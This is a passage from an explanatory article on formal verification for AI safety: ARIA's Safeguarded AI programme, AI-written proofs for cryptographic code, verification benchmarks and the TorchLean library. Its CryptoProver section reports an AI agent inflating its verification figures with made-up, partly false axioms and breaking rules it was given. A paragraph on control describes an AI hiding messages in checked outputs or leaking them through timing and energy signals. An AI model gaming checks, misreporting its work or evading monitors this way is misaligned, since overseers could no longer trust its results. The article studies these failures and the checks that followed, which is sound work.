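When *V* is itself a network, checking it can again require a lot of computation. It means proving that *V* falls throughout a region of states, which is the same kind of problem that neural network verifiers face, with the same exponential worst case. Checking may still take much less computation than searching, but only if the networks are small or the verifier produces evidence that a simpler program can check.

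### Storing proofs and merging them

Most version-control software merges changes to code by comparing lines of text. Suppose one agent working on the refrigerator raises the amount of heat that the open door may let in. Another agent uses the old amount to prove a theorem that the air stays in the safe range, and adds it to a different file. A line-by-line merge accepts both changes, so the project now contains a theorem whose proof no longer works.

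The infrastructure that Ammann describes would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects and merge them according to their meaning. In the refrigerator project, it would report that the new heat limit breaks the theorem. The database could also refuse any new entry without a valid proof, making proof checking and database checking one operation. A stored theorem would then be true as long as the proof checker and its axioms are sound. However, the theorem would still be about the model, and the database could not check whether real doors obey the limit.

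Ammann expects many agents to search for proofs at once, so each would work on its own copy and synchronise later. The system would check proofs in parallel, recheck only what a change affects, and keep a record of abandoned attempts. Databases, proof assistants and version-control systems already do parts of this. The plan depends on engineers combining these features into one system designed for AI agents, which may not work.

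### What people would still decide

If machines check the proofs, the most dangerous mistakes are in the specifications and assumptions. The interaction layer is meant to help people get those right. Authoring tools would let an engineer and an AI system build a model together, moving between ordinary language, diagrams and formal statements. Elicitation tools would help people state what they want, including things they know but have never written down. For the refrigerator, such a tool might ask a pharmacist whether ten minutes at 9 °C is worse than a day at 8 °C.

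Auditing tools would look for surprising consequences of a specification. For example, the requirement above covers only the air temperature, so a vial pressed against the cooling plate could freeze while the air stays at 5 °C. A good auditing tool would show the engineer that case before anyone relied on the proof. After deployment, a monitor would compare measurements with the world model and raise an alarm when they don't match.

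Other projects deal with questions that software can't settle. Stakeholders may disagree about acceptable risks, and a regulator needs reason to believe that a company's proof describes the machine the company actually sells. Ammann hopes that a small human team could eventually direct and audit a much larger group of agents. That depends on whether people can notice what is missing from a specification, which an experiment could measure by deliberately leaving out requirements and counting how many of the omissions auditors find.

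### What teams had delivered by October 2026

In October 2026, ARIA said it was still building and testing the toolkit. In August, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list contained 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. ARIA wants the projects to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the common languages. The list gives each project's status but no results.

Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper on combining Lyapunov functions through assume-guarantee reasoning. It is by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead two of the theory projects. Under this reasoning, each part of a system has a guarantee that holds as long as its neighbours' guarantees hold. The refrigerator's *V* is a small example of a combined function, because it adds a term for the air to a weighted term for the plate.

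The reading list also includes CatColab, the Topos Institute's online environment for building formal models together. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled database, lists CatColab among the programme's infrastructure grants. Its list of grants for the interaction layer includes a University of Michigan project on working with AI agents in an environment that uses type theory, the logic behind Lean and Rocq.

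ARIA chose nine teams for the earlier applications phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the programme's teams, SAILS, works on pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified promising uses. The team is now working with industrial partners on AI products. This is useful preparation, but it doesn't yet show that an AI system can run a supply chain under a proved guarantee.

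The cybersecurity work has only just begun. ARIA's cybersecurity call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for teams that use AI to build and verify security-critical software. Each team works in eight-week cycles. It builds and proves for six weeks, an independent "red team" attacks the result for a week, and the builders spend the last week studying the attacks and choosing a new target. ARIA planned to fund three to six building teams and one red team, and has since announced eight projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. If they started on 1 September as planned, the first cycle ends in late October. A second round of applications closes on 31 October, and applicants should hear by 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice.

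The call builds on HACMS, an earlier programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA installed formally verified software in vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers. The obstacle was the labour required. According to ARIA, verifying one component, the seL4 operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI-written proofs could reduce that labour considerably.

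### Is the world model good enough?

The refrigerator's certificate is a proof about two equations, and neither includes the effect of an open door. If someone leaves the door open and the room adds one degree every minute, the air settles 2 degrees above its target instead of returning to it, even though the proof is correct.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) develops this objection at length. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. One analysis attributed about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

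Dickson considers biology far harder. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect people, scientists would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, deliberately simple cell's life, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need to measure the body's starting state, and Google's map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

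Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about models, but she replies in her 2025 essay that a model does not have to be exact, as long as it includes everything the real system could do. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. Suppose the refrigerator door can open at any time but never warms the air by more than 1 degree per minute. Once the plate is at its target, an air error of at most 2 degrees becomes at most 2/2 + 1 = 2 degrees a minute later, so the air stays between 3 and 7 °C. We can prove this without predicting when the door will open or knowing the exact starting temperature.

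A model has to cover how the real system can behave, but if it also allows for much more than that, the engineers may not be able to prove what they need. If they allow for 2 degrees per minute to be safe, the guaranteed range widens to 4 degrees either side of the target, and they can no longer prove that the vaccine stays between 2 and 8 °C.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, doubts that anyone can achieve both in the cases that matter. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the biological proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls the agenda "vaporware", asks for a demonstration, and accuses advocates of using well-understood, closed domains to argue that the method is feasible but dangerous near-future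 AI to argue that it is important.

The second complaint is partly fair. Ammann herself considers the method unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for areas where the science is solid, such as power grids and supply chains. One reader asked what share of economically valuable work would qualify. Without an estimate, it is hard to judge how much protection the approach offers.

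Ammann also has a proposal for viruses that avoids simulating a body. Scientists would compare every protein that a virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus could not infect anyone. She admits that this is currently too hard and would block some useful gene therapies. An overapproximation is also sound only if its builders have thought of every mechanism that matters, and this one leaves out a route to harm that Dickson mentions, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

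Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's co-authors, proposes a more modest version. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and engineers would prove that a DNA synthesis machine can make only those sequences. This seems a stronger answer than Ammann's because the proof is about a machine people designed, not the human body. But the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and the engineers would have to model physical tampering with the machine.

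Dickson also assumed that advocates want to guarantee a failure rate of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the programme, replied that a specification can instead set a limit on the probability of harm. His reply corrects Dickson's description of the proposal, but a limit of 1% still depends on the same world model and is wrong if the model is wrong.

Ammann's other defence is to monitor the system as it runs. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this is an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believes the guarantee. I think this overlooks the guarantee's conditions. The refrigerator's guarantee holds if the door adds no more than 1 degree per minute, which a monitor can test. An air error above 2 degrees would show that an assumption had failed while there was still 1 degree of margin. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller may act only while a simpler, trusted one could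 still bring the system back to safety. But the backup has to survive whatever went wrong, so a second compressor on the same power supply would not help in a power cut.

An AI system might hide a message in a solution that passes every check. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one, so that the system can only choose whether to give it or decline. A reader pointed out that the system could still send information through its response time or energy use, physical signals that a purely digital gatekeeper can miss.

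Cybersecurity reduces the problem because less of the world has to be modelled. ARIA concentrates on attacks made by sending bits through wires, and excludes phishing, misconfiguration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. It estimates that the attacks it includes account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. ARIA concedes that even here a specification may be incomplete and a list of possible attacks may omit a real one, so it is paying a red team. ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because of faster AI progress, but the choice also lets the programme start where Dickson's objection is weakest.

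A stronger test would be to run a physical system with a neural controller for long enough to compare its failures with the guaranteed limit. The funding round that ARIA dropped was for such applications. Ammann still names energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, and is considering another call for applications in 2027, the programme's final year.

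## AI-written proofs for conventional software

ARIA's cybersecurity teams depend on AI systems that can write proofs about real programs, and several groups have already used such systems on cryptographic code. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong et al., 2026) reports that an AI agent took 11.4 hours and $466.99 in model fees to verify a library that the messaging app Signal uses. Three people had earlier spent five months verifying the same library. However, the agent had existing material to work from, and its proof does not cover every possible failure.

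### Propose, check and try again

A person describes what the software should do, usually in a few sentences of ordinary language. An AI system turns the description into a formal specification, which the person reads and corrects. The AI system then writes code and a proof that the code meets the specification. A checker accepts the proof or returns an error, for example that it could not establish a claim on line 12. If there is an error, the AI system changes the proof or the code and submits it again. Brun and colleagues add an outer loop in which the person revises the specification in response to counterexamples found along the way.

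Most systems automate only part of this. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) define "vericoding" as having a model write both the code and the proof from a finished formal specification. Their program sends the model a file with gaps, inserts the model's answers, runs the checker and returns any error messages. The model usually gets five attempts. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) starts with a requirement in ordinary language and has agents produce the specification as well.

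Language models often write proofs that are wrong, but a reliable checker rejects these, so they only waste time. If one attempt in twenty succeeds and attempts are independent, fifty attempts will include at least one valid proof about 92% of the time. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of the vericoding benchmark, compares finding a valid proof to finding a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than recognising the needle afterwards. Tegmark (2025), *Provably Safe AI*, puts the size of a proof checker at 300 lines of Python. That is a reasonable figure for the core of a proof assistant, but some verification tools also rely on much larger automatic solvers.

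The argument fails if the author of a proof can change what the checker checks, as Sun and colleagues discovered with an early version of their system, CryptoProver. They took a verified copy of the Signal library and replaced every proof with `admit()`, a command that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, leaving 1,178 gaps for the agent to fill. After 451 rounds and $1,452, the agent reported that 97.1% of the library was verified. A manual audit found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms (statements the verifier takes for granted) that the agent had made up, and ten of these were false for some inputs. Five other proofs worked in their own files but broke proofs elsewhere.

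The agent's instructions had forbidden both. Only the ban on changing the specification under proof held in all 451 rounds, and software enforced that ban. Sun and colleagues therefore turned the other rules into automatic checks that reject any new axiom, re-verify every edited file, and stop the agent from copying the original proof from the project's version history. The model had been capable of doing the work without breaking the rules, and in a fresh session it proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45.

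### A specification for sorting

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and an AI system drafts this specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

`ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]`

Here `r` is the result and `|r|` is its length. The line requires each number to be no larger than any number after it, so the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list, even when given 3, 1, 3, passes verification because an empty list has no two numbers that could be in the wrong order.

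To repair the specification, we also require the result to be a rearrangement of the input `a`:

`ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)`

A multiset records how often each number occurs but not their order. A set would be too weak because it ignores repetitions, so a program given 3, 1, 3 could return 1, 3. With both lines in place, the only acceptable output is 1, 3, 3.

The specification still sets no limit on running time. A program that tries every possible order until it finds a sorted one satisfies both lines, but for 20 different numbers it might have to try 2.4 × 10^18 orders. If someone adapts the specification to sort customers by age, it will allow customers of the same age to appear in any order, which may matter to whoever uses the list.

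The person now has to judge two lines instead of reading the longer, harder code of a fast sorting program. This takes less reading but a different skill. The first line is correct, so to see the problem a person has to think of a bad program that the line allows. Burns and colleagues expect the same shift, from code to specifications, in software development generally.

### What the developer sees

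Dafny and Verus, a verifier for programs in the language Rust, put the specification next to the code and try to find the proof automatically. In the proof assistant Lean, the developer states a separate theorem about the code and directs the proof. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, give a small function that makes a good comparison. For any whole number x below 6,658, it computes the remainder after division by 3,329:

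`quotient = (x * 1290168) >> 32`

`result = x - quotient * 3329`

The operation `>> 32` divides by 2^32 and drops the fraction. For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the function correctly returns 1,671. The constant 1,290,168 is 2^32/3,329 rounded up. If a programmer rounded it down instead, the function would still be right for 6,657 of the 6,658 inputs, but for x = 3,329 it would return 3,329 instead of 0. Random tests could easily miss this error, but nobody could prove the faulty version correct.

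In Verus, the developer would give the function a `requires` clause stating that x is less than 6,658 and an `ensures` clause stating that the result is the remainder. Verus turns the code and these clauses into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a solver for such formulas. If Z3 succeeds, the developer does not have to look at a proof, but if it fails, the developer has to work out what additional fact would help.

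A proof about a loop usually needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. In a program that finds the largest number in a list, the invariant might be that "largest so far" is at least as large as every number read so far. People who use verification tools spend much of their time finding such statements, and so do AI systems.

Ho and colleagues first use a tool called Aeneas to translate the Rust function into Lean, so the Rust code does not have to change. Lean then displays the facts established so far and the goal that remains. Near the end of this proof, the facts include the limit on x and the value of each intermediate step, and the goal is to show that the result equals the remainder. The developer responds with tactics, which are commands that simplify or prove a goal. One tactic steps through the function and leaves three goals: showing that the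 second multiplication does not produce a number too large for the computer to store, that the subtraction does not go below zero, and that the function's result is correct. Another tactic proves all three.

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that uses Dafny, Verus and Lean, reports that the main difficulty is syntax in Dafny and Verus, and finding a proof in Lean. An AI agent can read Lean's list of facts and goals as easily as a person can, if the agent's software shows it the list often enough.

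### Benchmark results

The vericoding benchmark contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues collected them from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and used language models to translate many of them between languages. They then tested nine general-purpose models on the tasks that passed their quality checks. Claude Opus 4.1 solved the most tasks in Dafny (67.5%), and GPT-5 solved the most in Verus (30.9%) and Lean (17.9%). The paper's headline figures, 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean, are the shares of tasks that at least one of the nine models solved.

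Verina and CLEVER, two earlier benchmarks with 189 and 161 Lean tasks, originally asked models to write the specification too. Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications. Because they also had versions of most of these problems in Dafny and Verus, their results show how much the language matters:

| Solved by at least one of nine models | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina problems | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
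| HumanEval problems (CLEVER in Lean) | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| Arithmetic on very long numbers | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |
| All tasks in the main comparison | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

Bursuc and colleagues think that Lean scores were low mainly because models had trained on Lean proofs about mathematics rather than programs. Their procedure also showed the model the state of its proof only five times, whereas a person working in Lean sees it constantly. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it uses Rust's fixed-size numbers, so a proof must also show that no calculation overflows. Most models wrote the code easily but failed on the proof.

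Some of the successes are less impressive than they look. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five of them from each combination of language and source, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated. A weak specification may have a trivial solution, as the first sorting specification does. Adding a plain-language description, which might have made up for a vague specification, did not significantly improve the models' scores on the Verina problems.

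All nine models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what newer ones can do. DafnyBench is an easier test of 782 programs, in which the model is given the code and adds only the hints that the verifier needs. The best result for a single model on DafnyBench rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1.

Newer benchmarks use existing codebases. Dalek Bench, one of the two main tests in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), involves filling in missing Lean proofs within a whole project. *SWE-Proof* (2026) adds formal specifications and proofs to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems users reported in Python projects. The task descriptions are vague about what the user wants, and the paper identifies writing the specification as the main unsolved problem.

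### Verifying whole libraries

Ho and colleagues verified 16,700 lines of Rust with 237,000 lines of Lean. The Rust code belongs to or extends SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library of Windows. It includes SHA-3, which computes digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, a way of exchanging keys that should withstand quantum computers. Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026) states that preview builds of Windows already use both. Some of the other verified code is experimental. The team found minor flaws in the deployed code.

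AI agents wrote the proofs and helped draft the specifications, which experts reviewed. At the start of the project, verifying one part of ML-KEM took about six months. By September 2026, an agent took about a week to specify, write and verify an additional algorithm, and people spent a few days reviewing the work. Ho and colleagues do not calculate a productivity gain from these figures because their tools and the agents changed throughout the project.

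Other teams report savings of a similar order:

- Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes the verification of the borrow checker for the programming language Move, a component that checks how programs use references to data. It took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without.
- *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that agents reduced the cost of verified security software written in Ada/SPARK by a factor of roughly 20 to 40.
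- Milnes (2026), in *APAS-VERUS*, describes using AI to implement and verify all 121 algorithm variants from a textbook, 81 of them parallel.

These are mostly developers' accounts of their own projects, and nobody did the same work both with and without AI. People still had to direct the AI. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), which used Claude Code to verify published algorithms, found human supervision especially important when the approach had to change.

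CryptoProver's result is closer to a controlled comparison, because people had already verified the same code, the curve25519-dalek library. But Sun and colleagues gave the agent the contracts of the public functions (what each requires and guarantees), the definitions they use, and a library of arithmetic facts and axioms. The agent wrote all the intermediate claims and proofs, and Verus accepted the result with 2,031 checks and no errors. The agent's 11.4 hours therefore don't include deciding what the library should guarantee, which is some of the hardest human work. CryptoProver also verified a previously unverified implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, again with specifications written by people.

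### The Signal verification effort

Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO announced a project called Signal Shot on 21 April 2026. According to de Moura's *Lean* (2026), the project aims to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean. Slides from a talk by Tegmark and the foundation set out three stages. In the first, one group proves that the protocols are secure against a model of an attacker, while another proves that individual Rust functions compute what they should. The second stage connects the two sets of proofs, since a proof that a protocol is secure is little help if the code implements something slightly different. The third stage covers how ongoing conversations are managed and how the protocols work together.

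Tegmark said in 2025 that Signal would be the first formally verified messaging app, but the verification stages cover Signal's protocols and Rust libraries, not the whole app on a user's phone. In April 2026 the first stage was still under way, and the slides included a call for volunteers to supply specifications and proofs. At that point, according to *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026), people wrote the specifications, agents could write the proofs, Lean checked that the proofs were correct, and people checked that they were readable and easy to maintain.

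The Beneficial AI Foundation has two separate efforts to verify the Rust library curve25519-dalek, one in Verus and one in Lean. The foundation's *Curve25519-dalek* lists what users of the Lean verification have to trust: Lean's proof checker, the translation from Rust by Aeneas, the specifications, and hand-written descriptions of code outside the library. The project sometimes modifies the Rust code so that Aeneas can translate it, and publishes the changes. The foundation's software for displaying such projects also lists every axiom and unfinished proof, with the reason for each, so users can see what a "verified" label depends on.

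### What the proofs leave out

Critics of formal verification point out that verified code depends on other components that are unverified. For SymCrypt, Ho and colleagues list the Rust compiler, the tools that translate Rust into Lean, and hand-written models of some library functions and special processor instructions. They also assume that other programs call the verified functions with permitted inputs. In the remainder example, a program that passes in x = 10,000 has no guarantee of a correct result.

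The proofs also do not cover side channels, which are physical signals, such as running time, that can reveal a secret key. SymCrypt's developers write the code so that its timing should not depend on secrets, and they test the compiled program for leaks, but they have not proved that there are none. The proof of ChaCha20 covers only the portable version of the code, not the versions that use SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once. Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography* also does not cover hardware faults or prove the mathematical assumption that the underlying cryptographic problem is hard to solve.

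These proofs are still useful. A proof that covers a function's arithmetic rules out every error there, so reviewers can concentrate on the remaining assumptions. But any claim of correctness has to come with a list of those assumptions, or people will think the proof shows more than it does.

### Keeping proofs up to date

The ratio of proof to code can be much higher than CompCert's. *PROMISE* (2026) cites CertiKOS, an operating-system kernel with nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code. SymCrypt's Lean development is about 14 times as long as the Rust code it covers. These counts include different things, but they suggest that AI has made proofs easier to write without making them shorter. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* cites a survey of 32 deployed verified systems in which the largest efforts covered at most hundreds of thousands of lines of code and took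 teams of experts several person-years.

*ProofCoder* (2026) notes that changing code or its specification can invalidate finished proofs. Suppose a programmer speeds up the remainder function by replacing its formula. The theorem stays the same, but its proof may fail because it followed the old formula step by step. Someone then has to find out whether the new formula is wrong or only needs a new proof.

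In SymCrypt, the Rust code and the Lean proofs are in separate files. After a change, the tools translate the code again and rerun the proofs, and agents try to repair any that fail. Ho and colleagues report that this removes much of the tedium, despite frequent changes to both the code and the tools. ARIA's planned infrastructure is meant to recheck only what a change affects. There is less evidence about upkeep than about first-time verification. It would help to follow a verified library through a year of releases and record the hours of human work each code change required.

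### Checking the specification

A better prover does not help with a wrong specification. A dispute about libcrux, another verified cryptographic library, shows how one could go unnoticed. Cryspen, which makes libcrux, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. In a critical reply, Symbolic Software (2026) claims to have found three, two in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM and one in a proof that the documentation describes as complete. If this is right, the proof checker could not have caught the two specification errors, because it compares the code with the specification and has nothing to compare the specification with.

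*The Prover Is the Judge* also reports that some defects in its agent-written software got past the prover. The developers found them only by running known test cases, connecting the software to other real systems, or reading the specifications. The paper concludes that agents achieve only what they get feedback on.

Several tools give people feedback on a specification before anyone relies on it. Microsoft Research's TiCoder uses tests to find out what a person wants. For a sorting program, the user might have to choose whether 3, 1, 3 should become 1, 3, 3 or 1, 3. Most people can answer this, even if they would miss the difference between a set and a multiset in a formula. The system can then discard any program whose output doesn't match the answer.

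The same group uses program verifiers to test specifications symbolically, without running any code. A good specification should accept the right output for a known input and reject wrong ones. For the input 3, 1, 3, a specification that only requires the output to be in order accepts 1, 3, 3, but it also accepts the empty list, so it is too weak. Also requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input rules out the empty list. Such tests can expose a bad specification, but they do not prove that one is complete. Neither method would reveal the missing rule for customers of the same age unless one of the examples contained two such customers.

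The SymCrypt team checks its Lean specifications in several ways. The specifications follow the published standards almost line by line, so a reviewer can compare the two. They are also programs, so the team can run them on official test cases. The team also proves that the specifications have properties the algorithms should have, such as that decryption reverses encryption. For developers who do not know Lean, Microsoft Research describes automatically generated web pages that show what each theorem assumes and guarantees, so a developer can notice if a guarantee is weaker than expected.

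These checks work well for cryptography because expert committees have already written down what each algorithm must compute, often as pseudocode with test cases. An online shop has no such document. Its owner may want refunds to be "fair" but only realise what that means when a customer returns half of a discounted order. An AI system can ask about that case and turn the answer into a rule, but the owner still has to decide what the shop should do.

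## TorchLean: neural networks inside a proof assistant

The SymCrypt proofs concern Lean translations of Rust code, so relying on them also means relying on the translator. The problem is worse for neural networks, which usually pass through several formats between training and use, and the version someone verifies is often not the one that runs. In *TORCHLEAN*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap with a Lean library for defining a network once, then training it, running it and proving things about it. They published the first version in February 2026 and have since revised it.

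### Four ways to verify the wrong network

Developers often write and train networks in PyTorch, a Python library. To verify one, they usually export it to ONNX, a file format that most verifiers can read. George and colleagues describe four ways the resulting proof can fail to apply to the network that runs.

Export can change the network. Some exporters run the program once on a sample input and record the operations it performs. Suppose the program is `if a > b then a else b` and the sample is a = 7 and b = 3. The record then contains only "return a", and a verifier could use it to prove that the output never exceeds a, which is false for the program. ONNX can also be interpreted in different ways because it has no formal definition. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation explained convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence.

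Arithmetic can differ too, because most verifiers ignore rounding errors like the one that made the hand-made maximum network return 0 instead of 1. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit such errors to refute robustness claims that a verifier had accepted.

A certificate can also be correct but cover too little. Bounds on a neural controller's output do not show that a machine stays safe as the controller repeatedly acts on it. If a network models a physical process, engineers may need bounds on its derivatives as well as its values, and both sets of bounds must apply to the same network.

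Ordinary programming mistakes are the fourth cause. An image network needs a rule for handling positions beyond the edge of the picture, and a language model needs a mask that hides later words while it learns to predict the next one. If the exported network and the running network follow different rules, the proof applies only to the exported one.

### One graph, several kinds of number

Networks compute with tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as lists, tables or stacks of tables. In PyTorch, a tensor's shape is known only when the program runs, but TorchLean makes the shape part of the tensor's type. A table with two rows and three columns is a function that takes a row number from 0 to 1 and a column number from 0 to 2 and returns a number, so row 5 is not a valid input. If one layer produces 128 numbers and the next expects 784, Lean rejects the network before it runs.

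TorchLean translates the network into a computation graph, a list of elementary steps in which each step uses only inputs and earlier results. This graph is its intermediate representation, the common form that all the tools work on. For the maximum of two numbers it has three steps:

1. z = a − b
2. r = ReLU(z)
3. y = b + r

The graph does not fix what kind of number a and b are. George and colleagues define each operation so that the same graph can be read over exact real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers, intervals, or affine bounds, which are limits of the form "a constant plus a multiple of each input". The maximum network gives:

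| Kind of number | Inputs | z | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | a = 1, b = −10^20 | 10^20 + 1 | 10^20 + 1 | 1 |
| 32-bit floats | a = 1, b = −10^20 | about 10^20 | about 10^20 | 0 |
| Intervals | a and b from 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Affine upper bounds | a and b from 0 to 1 | a − b | (a − b + 1)/2 | (a + b + 1)/2 |

The first two rows run the network, and the last two bound its behavior over a whole region of inputs. All four use the same graph, so the network can be verified without exporting it first. Sharing the graph also makes disagreements between the rows visible, such as the 0 in the second row.

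The graph must be finite and free of loops, and its sequence of operations cannot depend on the data. To represent a network that processes a sequence word by word, a programmer therefore has to unroll it into a fixed number of steps. Most feedforward networks already have this form, unlike most conventional programs.

### The theorem about gradients

Training depends on backpropagation, which works backwards through the graph to find how the output would respond to a small change in each input or weight. Programmers trust it because they have tested it heavily. George and colleagues proved it correct for any graph *G* that meets certain conditions:

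backprop(*G*, *x*, *s*) = (*DG*(*x*))ᵀ *s*

Here *x* is the input and *DG*(*x*) is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The superscript means that the table's rows and columns are swapped, and *s* contains the weight for each output. For a network with one output and *s* = 1, the result is the ordinary gradient.

In the maximum network with a = 7 and b = 3, the backward pass starts with 1 at y. Because y = b + r, it sends 1 to b and 1 to r. Since z is positive, the ReLU passes the 1 on to z, which sends 1 to a and −1 to b. The two contributions to b add up to 0, so the gradient is 1 for a and 0 for b. This is correct, because a small change in b does not affect the larger number. If the software kept only the last contribution to b instead of adding the two, it would get −1 for b.

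The theorem requires a well-typed graph, exact real arithmetic, and a proof that the derivative rule for each operation is correct. Linear layers, tanh and softmax satisfy the last condition everywhere. ReLU satisfies it everywhere except at 0, where it has no derivative. In the maximum network, ReLU's input is 0 when a = b. The software still returns a fixed answer there, but the theorem does not apply. The proof also does not yet cover complete GPT-style models or several common operations, such as max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image.

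Because George and colleagues proved the rules operation by operation, a new network made from the same operations needs no new proof. Verifying a trained network rarely depends on the theorem, because a wrong gradient would probably produce a worse network but wouldn't invalidate a proof about the finished weights. The theorem matters more for properties that involve derivatives, as in stability proofs for systems that change continuously.

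### Three bounds on a maximum

If a and b are each between 0 and 1, the largest possible output is obviously 1, but a verifier has to prove this from the three steps.

Interval arithmetic keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for each step. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Adding b, which is at most 1, gives an upper limit of 2. This limit is true but loose, because interval arithmetic doesn't track how b and a − b are related. An output of 2 would need both to be 1, but then a would be 2, which is outside its range.

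Affine bounds preserve some of that connection. When z can range from *l* below zero to *u* above it, a straight line through the two ends of the ReLU's graph lies on or above it everywhere in between:

ReLU(z) ≤ *u*(z − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

With *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, this is (z + 1)/2. The output is then at most b + (a − b + 1)/2. Half of b cancels, leaving (a + b + 1)/2, which is never more than 1.5. The remaining error comes from the middle of the range, where the line is at 0.5 and the ReLU is at 0.

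Many lines lie below the ReLU, since ReLU(z) ≥ αz for every α between 0 and 1. Choosing α = 1 proves that the output is at least a, and choosing α = 0 proves that it is at least b. Affine bounds can therefore prove two of the three requirements in the maximum's specification exactly, if the verifier picks the right slope for each. The CROWN family of methods uses such bounds, and its α-CROWN version searches for good slopes automatically.

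The third option is to split the problem into cases. If a ≥ b, the ReLU leaves a − b unchanged and the output is a. If a < b, the ReLU gives 0 and the output is b. Both a and b are at most 1, so the limit is now exact. The two cases also prove the third requirement, that the output equals one of the inputs.

### Why accuracy costs computation

The errors grow when networks have more layers. Suppose we find the largest of many numbers between 0 and 1 by a knockout tournament, with a copy of the maximum network for every match. Each round doubles the interval limit and multiplies the affine limit by 1.5:

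| Numbers compared | True limit | Interval limit | Affine limit | Cases if every ReLU is split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.25 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | about 3.4 | 128 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | about 58 | 2^1023 |

Intervals need only two numbers per unit, so computing them takes little more work than running the network twice. A full affine bound needs a coefficient for every input, so for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, the upper and lower bounds of a single unit take about 6,000 numbers. Searching for good slopes adds many more passes through the network.

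Verifiers avoid most of the cases by using branch and bound. They first compute a quick bound on the whole region. If that bound doesn't prove the property, they split one ReLU into its two cases, or cut the input region in half, and try again on each part. ReLUs that are always on or always off in that region need no split. This can reduce the number of cases from too many to check to a few thousand, but that isn't guaranteed, and a verifier can still run out of time on a network with many undecided ReLUs.

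### Checking someone else's bounds

TorchLean has its own interval and affine methods, but other verifiers search much better, and TorchLean can use their results as certificates. The outside program supplies a bound for each step of the graph, together with any slopes it chose, and Lean recalculates each bound from the ones before it. For the maximum network, Lean would accept a claimed bound of 1.5 but reject 1.4, which the supplied line does not justify.

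A certificate proving a limit of 1 would have to contain both cases, and Lean would also check that they leave no gap between them. A certificate with a million cases takes a million checks. Once someone had found the refrigerator's Lyapunov function, checking it took only one line of algebra, but certificates for large networks can be nearly as long as the successful part of the search. Checking them still guards against mistakes in the verifier.

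### The experiments

George and colleagues tested TorchLean on 30 problems about fully connected networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each problem came with a region of inputs and a property to prove:

| Method | Proved, out of 30 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals in Lean | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Affine bounds in Lean | 6 | 22.60 s |
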